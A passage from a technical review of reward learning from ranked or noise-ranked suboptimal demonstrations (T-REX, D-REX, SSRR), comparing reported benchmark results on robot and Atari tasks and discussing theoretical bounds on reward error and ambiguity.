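to the totals. The parameters *c* and *y*₀ set the height of the curve, *x*₀ sets the noise level at which performance changes fastest, and *k* sets the steepness. SSRR then trains a new reward network to make each run's total match σ(ε), by minimizing the squared difference. If the curve is flat near zero, runs with 0% and 1% noise get nearly the same target.

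The smooth curve evens out errors in the initial reward, but it still depends on that reward. Nobody has judged how good the noisy runs are, and AIRL trains its reward to score the demonstrations above the policy's own behavior, so the curve mostly measures how quickly noisy runs stop resembling the demonstrations.

The initial reward can also be unreliable for noisy runs, because AIRL trains it mainly on behavior from the current policy. Chen and colleagues therefore created Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during this first stage to train the reward on a wider range of states.

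"Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression" compared SSRR with D-REX on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, a four-legged robot. Both methods received the same noisy runs from behavioral cloning, AIRL and Noisy-AIRL, to separate the effect of the reward-learning method from that of the data. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over five trials.

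| Source of noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Behavioral cloning | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The source of the runs often mattered more than the choice between ranking and regression. On Hopper, both methods failed with cloned runs and worked with runs from either version of AIRL, and SSRR's advantage over D-REX on the same data was small. The best evidence for regression comes from Ant, where SSRR reached 0.970 on the Noisy-AIRL runs and D-REX reached 0.199.

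The Hopper result for cloning is surprising because D-REX had beaten the best demonstration there in the original experiments. The standard Hopper and Ant tasks end when the robot gets into an unhealthy state, such as falling over. Chen and colleagues turned this rule off, which made the test harder and may partly explain the result. With the rule on, a run's true return depends almost entirely on how long it lasts, so even a constant reward of +1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward.

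Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2,853 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,619 for D-REX and 1,085 for the best demonstration. The corresponding scores were 3,298, 1,574 and 1,253 on Hopper, and 3,944, 2,185 and 1,202 on Ant. However, for each method Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained policies only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. A user without access to the true reward could not make that choice, and should probably expect lower scores.

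The SSRR paper also tests the method on a physical robot arm learning a topspin stroke in table tennis. The demonstrations were five mediocre strokes, recorded by moving the arm by hand, and SSRR created worse versions by adding random disturbances to the joint speeds. On successful shots, the trained policy's ball traveled 32% faster than in the demonstrations, and its downward acceleration, used to measure spin, was 14% higher. The paper reports this as 40% more topspin, presumably after allowing for gravity, which also pulls the ball down. The policy succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL.

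*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for building on D-REX instead of SSRR. AIRL takes a lot of computation and tends to perform poorly on tasks with complex inputs, such as Atari. SSRR also assumes that performance falls along a sigmoid, which could bias the reward if the true curve has a different shape. SSRR's results so far don't settle either point, since Chen and colleagues measured noise curves on Atari but tested the learned rewards only on robot tasks.

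### When noise is the wrong kind of damage

A random action does little harm at an unimportant moment. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration, noise during that time hardly matters, but the same amount during a difficult movement could ruin the attempt. Random behavior is also not the worst behavior. A HalfCheetah robot acting at random stays roughly where it is. It would earn less reward by running backward, but noise injection is unlikely to produce an example of that.

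Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raise both of these problems in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* and try to avoid them by weakening the learner instead of disturbing its actions. Their method, S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions, then fits a curve and regresses a reward as SSRR does. They tested three ways to weaken the policies: training on fewer demonstrations, using networks with fewer layers, and adding a penalty that pushes many of the network's weights to zero.

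On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty produced a reward with a correlation of 0.996 and a policy that earned 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. SSRR scored 2,853 in the 2020 paper, which used a different demonstration, so the comparison between the two methods is only approximate.

On Ant, all three versions of S3RR failed, with policies that earned between 944 and 956, below the average demonstration's 1,298. A high correlation didn't prevent this. Training on fewer demonstrations gave a reward with a correlation of 0.941, the same as SSRR's on HalfCheetah, where the policy succeeded.

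Weakening the learner doesn't guarantee steady degradation either. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained with a penalty strength of 1 or 100 performed well, while a strength of 10 produced random behavior, even though their method had labeled the policy with a strength of 100 as the most degraded. They conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task. S3RR also requires more computation, because each level of degradation needs its own AIRL training run.

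Tasks with long-term goals and opponents present a different problem. Crowley and colleagues studied capture-the-flag between autonomous boats, where the outcome depends partly on what the other team does. They rank runs by how much noise was added, but they add it to high-level choices such as "attack" or "defend" instead of to individual steering movements. They also discard any pair in which the less noisy run scored lower, or failed when the noisier run succeeded. This filter removes some ranking mistakes, but it requires someone to define the score and what counts as success, which is information D-REX was designed to do without.

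Rankings based on added noise are more reliable when the demonstrator is an expert, because noise can lower an expert's performance more. *PROF* (2025) evaluates candidate reward functions, written as code, by adding noise to the recorded states and actions of expert demonstrations. It favors candidates that give the originals higher returns than both the noisy copies and a set of unlabeled trajectories. This avoids running a policy in the environment, but a noisy copy may describe a sequence of events that could never happen.

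### What a noise ranking takes for granted

A person ranks demonstrations by judging their results, whereas D-REX ranks runs by how often it replaced the clone's actions with random ones. D-REX assumes only that the clone of the demonstrator does better than random action. Nobody watches the noisy runs or checks that the better-ranked ones achieved more.

The method can still improve on the demonstrator, particularly where the demonstrator's mistakes resemble random ones. If a player sometimes drifts into enemy fire, noise makes this happen more often, so the network learns to penalize it. An agent that optimizes the reward can then make the mistake less often than the demonstrator.

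Consistent bad habits are harder to handle. The Space Invaders novice from earlier spends most of the game hiding behind a barrier. The clone hides too, but random movements take its ship out into the open, so hiding becomes rarer as the noise increases, and the network may learn to reward it. A person ranking the novice's games could put those with the most hiding at the bottom, but a noise ranking puts the demonstrator's regular habits at the top whether or not they help.

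*Imitating the Imperfect* describes a method that needs no ranking and allows for consistent mistakes. It uses recordings from several demonstrators with different, unknown levels of skill. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each state and action, and the differences between demonstrators help separate optimal from suboptimal behavior. These differences alone don't reveal which behavior is the good one, so the method needs an expert's judgment on at least one example. D-REX doesn't need this judgment because it assumes that the demonstrator's behavior is good and random behavior is bad.

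## How far have the learned policies exceeded the demonstrations?

In the original experiments, agents trained with T-REX or D-REX usually scored higher than the best demonstration they learned from, sometimes many times higher. But the demonstrations were weak, and most came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents rather than people. Later tests by other groups have had mixed results.

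### T-REX on simulated robots and Atari games

Brown and colleagues recorded demonstrations from an agent at successive points in its training. For the robots, they kept only the worst demonstrations and grouped them into overlapping stages. Stage 1 of HalfCheetah contains the worst 9, stage 2 the worst 12 and stage 3 the worst 24, so the best demonstration improves from one stage to the next. For each Atari title, they used 12 complete games. On Enduro, they started from training update 3,100 because the agent had scored nothing for the first 3,000.

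The demonstrations were ranked by true return, so the ranking contained no mistakes. The last column of the table comes from separate experiments with less reliable rankings. In those experiments, the robot rankings follow the order in which the learning agent produced its attempts, and the Atari rankings come from paid online workers who compared videos of the games. The robot figures are distances traveled, and the Atari figures are game scores.

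| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, less reliable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
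| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. It also beat the best demonstration at every stage of HalfCheetah and Hopper. It scored nothing on Hero, a maze game. It covered less than a seventh of the best demonstration's distance on Ant at stage 2.

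An agent trained directly on the true reward shows how much room there was for improvement. It traveled a distance of 15.9 on Hopper, which T-REX nearly matched at stages 1 and 3, and 199.1 on HalfCheetah, where T-REX reached 143.4. T-REX's win on Ant at stage 1 means little, because T-REX traveled only 4.9 there, compared with 182.2 for the agent trained on the true reward.

The HalfCheetah policies improved on the demonstrations while keeping their style. In the stage 1 demonstrations, the robot crawls because the agent that produced them had not yet learned to walk upright. The T-REX policy trained on them crawls similarly but goes almost four times as far. The policy trained on the stage 3 demonstrations learned a gait that Brown and colleagues describe as near-optimal.

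They also compared T-REX with GAIL and with behavioral cloning from observation, which does not need the demonstrator's actions. The cloned policies scored below the average demonstration in all eight games, and GAIL beat the average only on Space Invaders. On Ant at stage 2, however, the cloned policy traveled farther than T-REX's, 26.6 to 7.3.

Weak demonstrations are easier to beat. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with both demonstrations and feedback given during training. According to Brown and colleagues, those demonstrations scored on average 38 times higher than the ones T-REX used. The agent beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, yet it outscored T-REX in four of the seven games on which both were tested. On Beam Rider, T-REX scored 3,336 points, well above its own best demonstration but far below the 19,844 points of the best one that Ibarz and colleagues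 used.

### Games that people played or ranked

The T-REX paper includes one experiment with human players and another with human judges. The players were novices whose games are in the Atari Grand Challenge dataset. Brown and colleagues removed games with duplicate scores, selected 12 of the rest for each Atari title, and again ranked them by score.

T-REX beat the best human score in three of the five games. One was Space Invaders. In the other two, it averaged 6,869 points on Q\*bert, where the best novice scored 875, and 20,000 on Video Pinball, where the best novice scored 4,210. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge and on Ms. Pac-Man, where it averaged 551 points, less than the average novice's 818. Brown and colleagues note that these two games, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives. Crowley and colleagues similarly say that T-REX struggles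 on games that need long-term planning.

For the experiment with human judges, Brown and colleagues reused the 12 recordings of partly trained agents. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and briefly described each game's goal to them. The workers watched two recordings side by side and chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six labels, and the majority answer became the ranking. The researchers dropped pairs with no clear majority, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game.

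The majority answers agreed with the true scores between 58.6% of the time (Enduro) and 88.1% (Breakout), compared with about 50% for random guessing. Even so, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed on Enduro, where the answers were least accurate, and on Hero, where it had also failed with a perfect ranking. On Pong it lost its narrow lead over the best demonstration, although 79.6% of the answers were correct.

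On Beam Rider, only 63% of the labels were correct, but T-REX scored slightly higher than it had with the true ranking. This seems to conflict with the Hopper test described earlier, in which performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The two tests involve different tasks and different kinds of mistake, so 15% is probably not a general limit. A person's mistakes may also do less harm when they mostly involve pairs of demonstrations that are similar in quality, but Brown and colleagues did not measure this.

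Neither experiment had people both play the games and rank the demonstrations. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the case where a person makes several poor attempts at a task and then ranks them, which is how someone might use T-REX when no score exists.

The time-ordered rankings on the robots, which required no one to judge the demonstrations, produced policies that beat the best demonstration at every stage except Ant stage 2, as the true rankings had. Results varied more on HalfCheetah at stage 3, with a standard deviation of 57.4 compared with 3.8 for the true ranking. Brown and colleagues write that these policies also outperformed GAIL everywhere except Ant stage 2, but their table shows GAIL ahead on Hopper at stage 3, 12.6 to 11.2.

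### D-REX on nine tasks

The D-REX experiments took demonstrations from partly trained agents and produced the ranking by adding noise, so no people took part. The table gives average scores under the true reward and, for the Atari games, the worst result. It also includes a simple baseline that gives the agent a reward of +1 for every step it survives.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step | Worst demonstration | Worst D-REX result |
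|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | – | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | – | – | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 | 900 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 | 17 | 62 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | 37 | 152 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | −5 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | 575 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 1 | 320 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624.0 | 190 | 575 |

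D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where it scored below the average demonstration. Its results on Hopper varied widely, with an average of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL scored higher, at 2,700. The large score on Q\*bert comes from a known loophole in the game.

Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration on the Atari games other than Q\*bert. This average includes a 168% drop on Pong, where percentages mean little because scores can be negative. Without Pong the average is 81%, and more than half of that comes from Beam Rider.

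The worst-case scores are more impressive. In five of the seven games, the worst of the 20 D-REX scores that Brown and colleagues recorded was higher than the best demonstration, so the averages for those games do not hide occasional failures. On Pong, however, the worst score was −21, the lowest possible.

### The best of three training runs

Two reinforcement learning runs with the same reward can produce very different policies because they start from different random parameters and explore differently. For all D-REX results and the T-REX Atari results, Brown and colleagues trained three policies and reported the one with the highest average true score. The T-REX robot results are more reliable because they average over five training runs.

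If the results of separate runs follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose D-REX policies for Space Invaders typically score 850, with a standard deviation of 150 between runs. The best of three would then average about 977, which is above the best demonstration's 930, although a typical run would score below it. The published standard deviations don't show whether this happened, because they apparently describe the spread among games played by the chosen policy.

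*DexSuite* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, gives an idea of how much selection can inflate a score. It took the version of each policy that had scored highest during training and retested it under new random conditions. For one imitation method, the success rate fell by an average of 7 percentage points. The selection was among saved versions of a policy, not separate training runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different for T-REX and D-REX.

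Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 221 to 32 on Breakout. But a method that succeeds in one run and fails in two would look the same in these tables as one that succeeds every time. Choosing the best run also requires the true reward, which a real user would not have.

The learned policies are at a disadvantage in one respect, because their average over 20 or 30 games is compared with the demonstrator's single best attempt. A policy exactly as good as the demonstrator would usually average below that best attempt.

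### How much comes from staying alive?

In many arcade games, surviving longer earns more points. Both methods also reward survival directly because of the sigmoid, so their agents might have improved just by staying alive. Brown and colleagues tested this for D-REX with a baseline that used the same training setup but gave a reward of +1 per step.

The survival baseline agents learned nothing from the demonstrations, yet they beat the best one on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. They achieved about two thirds of D-REX's improvement over the best demonstration on Beam Rider and about three quarters on Q\*bert. Beating the best demonstration in these games is therefore weak evidence that D-REX inferred the demonstrator's goal. A better measure is its lead over the baseline, which was 29% on Beam Rider, 32% on Q\*bert, 38% on Breakout and 80% on Space Invaders. On Pong the baseline did better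 than D-REX.

Enduro and Seaquest provide the clearest evidence that D-REX learned more than survival. A player can make either game last indefinitely by doing nothing, so the baseline agents scored 0 and 1, respectively, while D-REX averaged 247.9 and 801.

D-REX's ranking also included, at the bottom, four recordings per game of a player doing nothing. Brown and colleagues added them because agents sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a small reward at every step. Some of D-REX's advantage in Enduro and Seaquest may come from these recordings and not from the noise ranking. They can't explain all of it, since an agent can't beat the best Enduro demonstration just by staying active. In Seaquest, the screen with the lowest learned reward shows the player's submarine one frame before a shark hits it, so the network had apparently learned to recognize a specific danger.

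The T-REX experiments did not compare the learned reward with one given only for survival. In *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick (2020) suspected that T-REX teaches an agent little more than to survive longer. Working at AI Safety Camp, a program for early-career researchers, they applied T-REX to four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels. They recorded 2,000 games played by agents at different points in training, set 500 aside for testing, and trained reward networks on between 9 and 1,000 of the others.

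The networks predicted reasonably well which of two snippets came from the better game. But the correlation between learned and true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative, and policies trained on the learned reward did very poorly in exploratory tests. The learned reward mostly rose as a game went on, and the team thought the networks might be using the background images to tell late moments from early ones.

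They then gave the network the true score of each snippet, which T-REX would not normally have. This helped considerably, but on Fruitbot, where the player gains points for fruit and loses them for other items, the network still did not penalize those other items. Their account is an unfinished draft without tables of results, and they could not rule out an error in their code. Still, it raises the possibility that T-REX depends on features of the standard Atari games, which repeat the same levels and often reward survival.

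### Does the reward still work on better play?

A learned reward helps a policy outperform the demonstrations only if it gives higher scores to behavior that is better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues checked this with extrapolation plots. They collected trajectories that ranged from poor to much better than the best demonstration and plotted each one's total learned reward against its true return. If the reward extrapolates well, the points keep rising past the best demonstration's true return.

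They rescaled the predicted returns to the same range as the true ones, so the plots show whether the two rise together, but not whether the learned reward has the right size.

For T-REX, the plots mostly matched the results of training. The correlation was strong for HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the policies beat every set of demonstrations, and weaker for Ant, where they did not. Among the Atari games, Brown and colleagues found accurate extrapolation on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and the policies clearly beat the best demonstration in each. The correlation was weaker on Hero, where the policy failed, and on Pong, where it gained only four points.

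Q\*bert is the exception. The learned reward extrapolated poorly, but the policy scored about 40 times the best demonstration's score by repeating a trick that no demonstration contained. A high true score therefore does not prove that the method has recovered the demonstrator's goal.

The plots for D-REX show a fairly strong correlation on most tasks, even though D-REX had no information about true returns. Brown and colleagues obtained the better trajectories by training agents for longer on the true reward. These trajectories contain good play, so they can't be used to check whether the learned reward also gives high scores to some kinds of bad play. An agent that optimizes the learned reward may find such bad play, because it tries many things that an agent trained on the true reward would have abandoned.

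### Tests by other groups

Much of the follow-up work comes from researchers connected with the original papers. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), two of whom also worked on T-REX, report in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that Bayesian REX performs as well as or better than methods that learn a single reward function. The SSRR experiments provide some independent support for D-REX, which beat the best demonstration on all three robots, though only with rewards chosen for their correlation with the true reward.

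In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) tested the T-REX reward in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without any new attempts at the task. They ranked some of the recorded trajectories by true return, trained a T-REX reward on these rankings, and used it to score every step in the recordings. They then trained the policy with an algorithm that also penalized it for departing from the recorded actions.

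The tests used 12 standard datasets for simulated robots and one for a 3D city game, with scores averaged over five training runs. Training on T-REX's learned reward gave a combined score of 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the true reward, 616.4 for behavioral cloning and 468.1 for a constant reward. The low score for a constant reward shows that most of the result depended on what T-REX had learned. In the city game, though, all four methods scored between 33.1 and 34.5, so that test does little to distinguish them.

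The learned reward's apparent win over the true reward also depends on how the scores were selected. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the trajectories, and their main results report the best of the four scores for each robot dataset. Any single setting totals between 960 and 987 on the robot datasets, compared with 992 for the true reward. The learned reward was therefore almost as good as the true one, even with only 5% of the trajectories ranked. Because the penalty kept the policy close to the recorded behavior, this is stronger evidence that T-REX can score familiar behavior well than that it can extrapolate.

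Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, compared T-REX with their own new method. They used 100 demonstrations per task, mostly from partly trained agents, and sorted them into four quality levels for T-REX. They also tested a version of T-REX whose reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as a pole's angle or a robot's speed. The scores are averages over three training runs.

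| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar Lander | 112 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker2d | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

The standard version of T-REX beat the average demonstration in three of the six cases, but it beat the best one only on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. These demonstrations were much harder to beat than those in the original experiments. Scores in the Hopper set, for example, ranged from 6 to 3,441, so it included some very good attempts. Shah and colleagues also did little tuning for each task, and T-REX might have done better with more. It still performed well on HalfCheetah when they removed up to 40% of the demonstrations,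 starting with the best.

The human demonstrations came from non-experts who landed a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. T-REX averaged −569 on these, lower than the worst human attempt, which scored −419. Almost every method in the comparison did poorly on this task. Behavioral cloning scored −75, and only one of the five versions of Shah and colleagues' own method did better than the average player. They suggest that human play is harder to learn from because it tends to be less regular than an artificial agent's. Including the five Atari games, T-REX has three wins and three failures on tasks that people demonstrated.

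Shah and colleagues also measured whether each policy would be acceptable to the demonstrator. They counted how often the policy's attempt was at least as good as a demonstration on every feature, such as a cart's position, its speed and the angle of the pole. They divided this by how often one demonstration was at least as good as another. T-REX scored 0.04 on Cartpole and 0.00 on the other four tasks with artificial demonstrations, including the two where it had exceeded the average return. On Cartpole it kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrator.

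## When does theory guarantee an improvement?

The experiments show that an agent trained on a ranking can beat its demonstrations, but not whether it will do so on a new task. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that the agent is certain to beat the average demonstration under a condition that requires the learned reward to be accurate in every state. However, a ranking provides evidence only about the trajectories in it.

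### How accurate the learned reward has to be

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, R̂(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*), and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be as complex as the activations inside a neural network. The true reward *R*\* differs from the learned reward by some error ε(*s*) in each state, and ‖ε‖∞ is the size of the largest error in any state. (This ε is unrelated to the noise level in the previous sections.) The trained policy π̂ beats the average demonstration if

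*J*(π\* | *R*\*) − *J*(*D* | *R*\*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the difference between the true return of the optimal policy π\* and the average true return of the demonstrations *D*. On the right, ε_Φ is the policy error, the largest difference between π\* and π̂ in the expected discounted total of any single feature. The last term is the largest loss in return that errors in the reward can cause.

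The policy-error term can be large even when two policies earn the same return. For example, one policy may steer left around an obstacle and the other right, giving them quite different feature totals. A simpler version of the theorem avoids this term by assuming that π̂ is exactly optimal under the learned reward.

The learned reward is wrong by at most ‖ε‖∞ at each step, and the discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ). For any policy, the learned and true returns therefore differ by at most *c* = ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). The rest takes three steps:

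1. Under the learned reward, π\* earns at least its true return minus *c*.
2. Under the learned reward, π̂ earns at least as much as π\*, because π̂ is optimal for that reward.
3. The true return of π̂ is at least its learned return minus *c*.

Together these give *J*(π̂ | *R*\*) ≥ *J*(π\* | *R*\*) − 2*c*, so π̂ beats the average demonstration whenever the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds 2*c*.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. An error of 0.1 in the learned reward can then lower the return by up to 20. If the optimal policy has a return of 95, the theorem guarantees an improvement on a demonstrator who averages 70 but not on one who averages 80. An error of 0.5 can lower the return by up to 100, and the theorem then guarantees no improvement because no demonstrator can fall short of the optimal policy by more than that. Even a learned reward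 of 0.5 in every state, which contains no information about the task, has an error of at most 0.5.

The full loss of 20 can happen. Suppose an agent can stay forever in either of two states with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learned reward is 0.5 for both. The agent then has no reason to prefer the better state, and if it settles in the worse one, it earns 40 instead of 60.

The same argument works for the best demonstration if its return replaces the average. But the shortfall is then smaller, and in a game with randomness a lucky demonstration may score above the optimal policy's average, in which case no policy could beat it on average.

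The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the survival baseline in the D-REX experiments beat the best demonstration in three Atari games. A user also can't check the condition, because measuring ‖ε‖∞ requires the true reward.

### Why a low error on the data is not enough

A small average error would not give the same guarantee, because optimization moves the agent toward states where the learned reward is too high, even if those states were rare in the training data.

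*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes a simple case of this. A language model usually produces a good output, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally a bad one, with a true reward of −1. The learned reward is correct for the good output but gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is +1 and the model produces a bad output 1% of the time. On the model's ordinary outputs, the learned reward is then right 99% of the time, with a mean squared error of 0.04.

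Training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × learned reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly training optimizes the reward, as opposed to keeping the model close to its original behavior. The share of bad outputs becomes

0.01e^β / (0.99 + 0.01e^β).

This is 1% before training, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. The learned reward does not change during training, so its error on the original outputs stays at 0.04.

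Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the learned reward instead of the true one is at most

(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error on the labeled data.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labeled data. The exact definition also covers models trained on any blend of the learned and true rewards. In the example it is about 100, because training makes the bad outputs about 100 times as common.

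For T-REX, the labeled data are the ranked demonstrations. If the trained agent reaches a state that no demonstration contains, the coverage factor is infinite and a bound of this type guarantees nothing. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also relies on coverage to convert errors in predicted reward differences into a bound on the loss. A bound based on the largest error does not require coverage. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that grows with the reward model's largest error for best-of-N selection, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

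Collecting more data of the same kind may help only very slowly. Suppose the language-model example has 1,000 different bad outputs, and correctly labeling an output corrects the reward only for that output. At β = 10, there is a 95% probability that even after 180,000 labels on the model's ordinary outputs, the trained model would still produce bad outputs more than 70% of the time. A neural network generalizes from its labels, so it might need far fewer, but it might also generalize wrongly.

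An agent that picks the action with the highest learned reward can fall short of the best action however much data it has. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with a one-step decision and four actions, where the reward is fitted to comparisons between the actions and the average shortfall is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. This kind of failure can arise because an action with very few samples looks best by luck, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains.

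A pessimistic agent avoids this by lowering the estimated reward of actions it has little data on. In the four-action case, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of comparisons *n* grows. Pessimism also means that the data need to cover only the policy the agent is trying to match, rather than every policy it might choose. With ranked demonstrations, that policy could combine good stretches of different attempts, and so beat all of them. But there would be no guarantee of matching an optimal policy that behaves unlike any demonstration.

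These results favor judging a learned reward by the policy it produces. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in its analysis, measuring the true reward of the optimized policy instead of the reward model's accuracy on the original data.

### How far a ranking narrows down the reward

The learned reward's accuracy in unfamiliar states depends partly on how many different rewards fit the ranking. Brown and colleagues prove two results about this reward ambiguity. In both, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each candidate reward corresponds to a list of weights *w*.

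Write Φ(τ) for the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory τ. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the weights must satisfy

*w* · (Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ)) > 0.

Each comparison cuts the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and discards everything on one side. Brown and colleagues measure reward ambiguity as the volume that remains, after limiting the size of the weights so that the volume is finite.

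The first result is that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing which policy is optimal. Knowing the optimal policy means knowing that it is at least as good as each of the others. A total ranking includes those comparisons and adds comparisons among the other policies, which can shrink the set of possible reward functions but cannot enlarge it.

The extra comparisons in a ranking matter when circumstances change. Suppose an expert can take three actions, one best, one slightly worse and one disastrous. The expert always takes the best action, so a reward that scores the other two equally low fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the best action later stops working, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid the disastrous one, but a ranking of all three actions would give it a reason.

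The second result is that each random comparison halves the ambiguity, on average. To remove *x*% of it takes

*k* = log₂[1 / (1 − *x*/100)]

comparisons. Seven comparisons leave 1/128 of the original volume, so they remove 99% of the ambiguity.

Neither result applies directly to a dozen similar, poor demonstrations. The first requires a ranking of every policy, including the optimal one. Even a task with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies, and T-REX users typically have no optimal demonstration. The second requires correct comparisons drawn at random from all possible pairs of trajectories. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in practice and instead use noise injection to produce varied trajectories.

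The halving also depends on the simplifying assumption that each comparison is equally likely to eliminate any wrong reward. But a reward close to the true one agrees with it on most comparisons, so it is hard to eliminate. With two features and comparisons in random directions, each comparison has a θ/180° chance of eliminating weights at an angle θ from the true ones. Averaged over all angles, the share left after *k* comparisons is 1/(*k* + 1). Seven comparisons leave 12.5% of the ambiguity, and removing 99% of it takes 99 comparisons.

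With many features, the halving is more accurate at first, because most wrong weights lie at nearly a right angle to the true ones. But the remaining volume is then a poor measure of how tightly the comparisons constrain the weights. With 1,000 features, seven comparisons could remove about 99% of the volume while constraining the weights in at most seven directions, leaving at least 993 unconstrained.

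### An example with distance and leg speed

Similar demonstrations provide less information than their number suggests, because their comparisons repeat one another. Suppose a robot attempts a task three times, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the distance it covered and the speed of its legs. The attempts have feature values (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and are ranked in that order from worst to best. All three pairs give the same constraint, that the two weights must add up to more than zero, and a hundred more attempts along the same line would add no information.

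The table shows three rewards that fit the ranking and how they score two new behaviors. In behavior A, the robot covers a distance of 10 at a leg speed of 3, and in behavior B, it stays in place while its legs move at a speed of 12.

| Weights on distance and leg speed | Three demonstrations | Behavior A (10, 3) | Behavior B (0, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 12 |
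| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 2, 3 | 6.5 | 6 |

All three rewards give each demonstration the same score, so they have the same ranking loss. Testing them on further attempts with equal distance and leg speed would not distinguish between them either.

If the true reward is distance, an agent trained to maximize leg speed chooses B and earns a true return of 0, less than the worst demonstration's. The leg-speed reward has no error on the demonstrations but an error of 12 on B, so ‖ε‖∞ can be large even when the learned reward fits the demonstrations perfectly.

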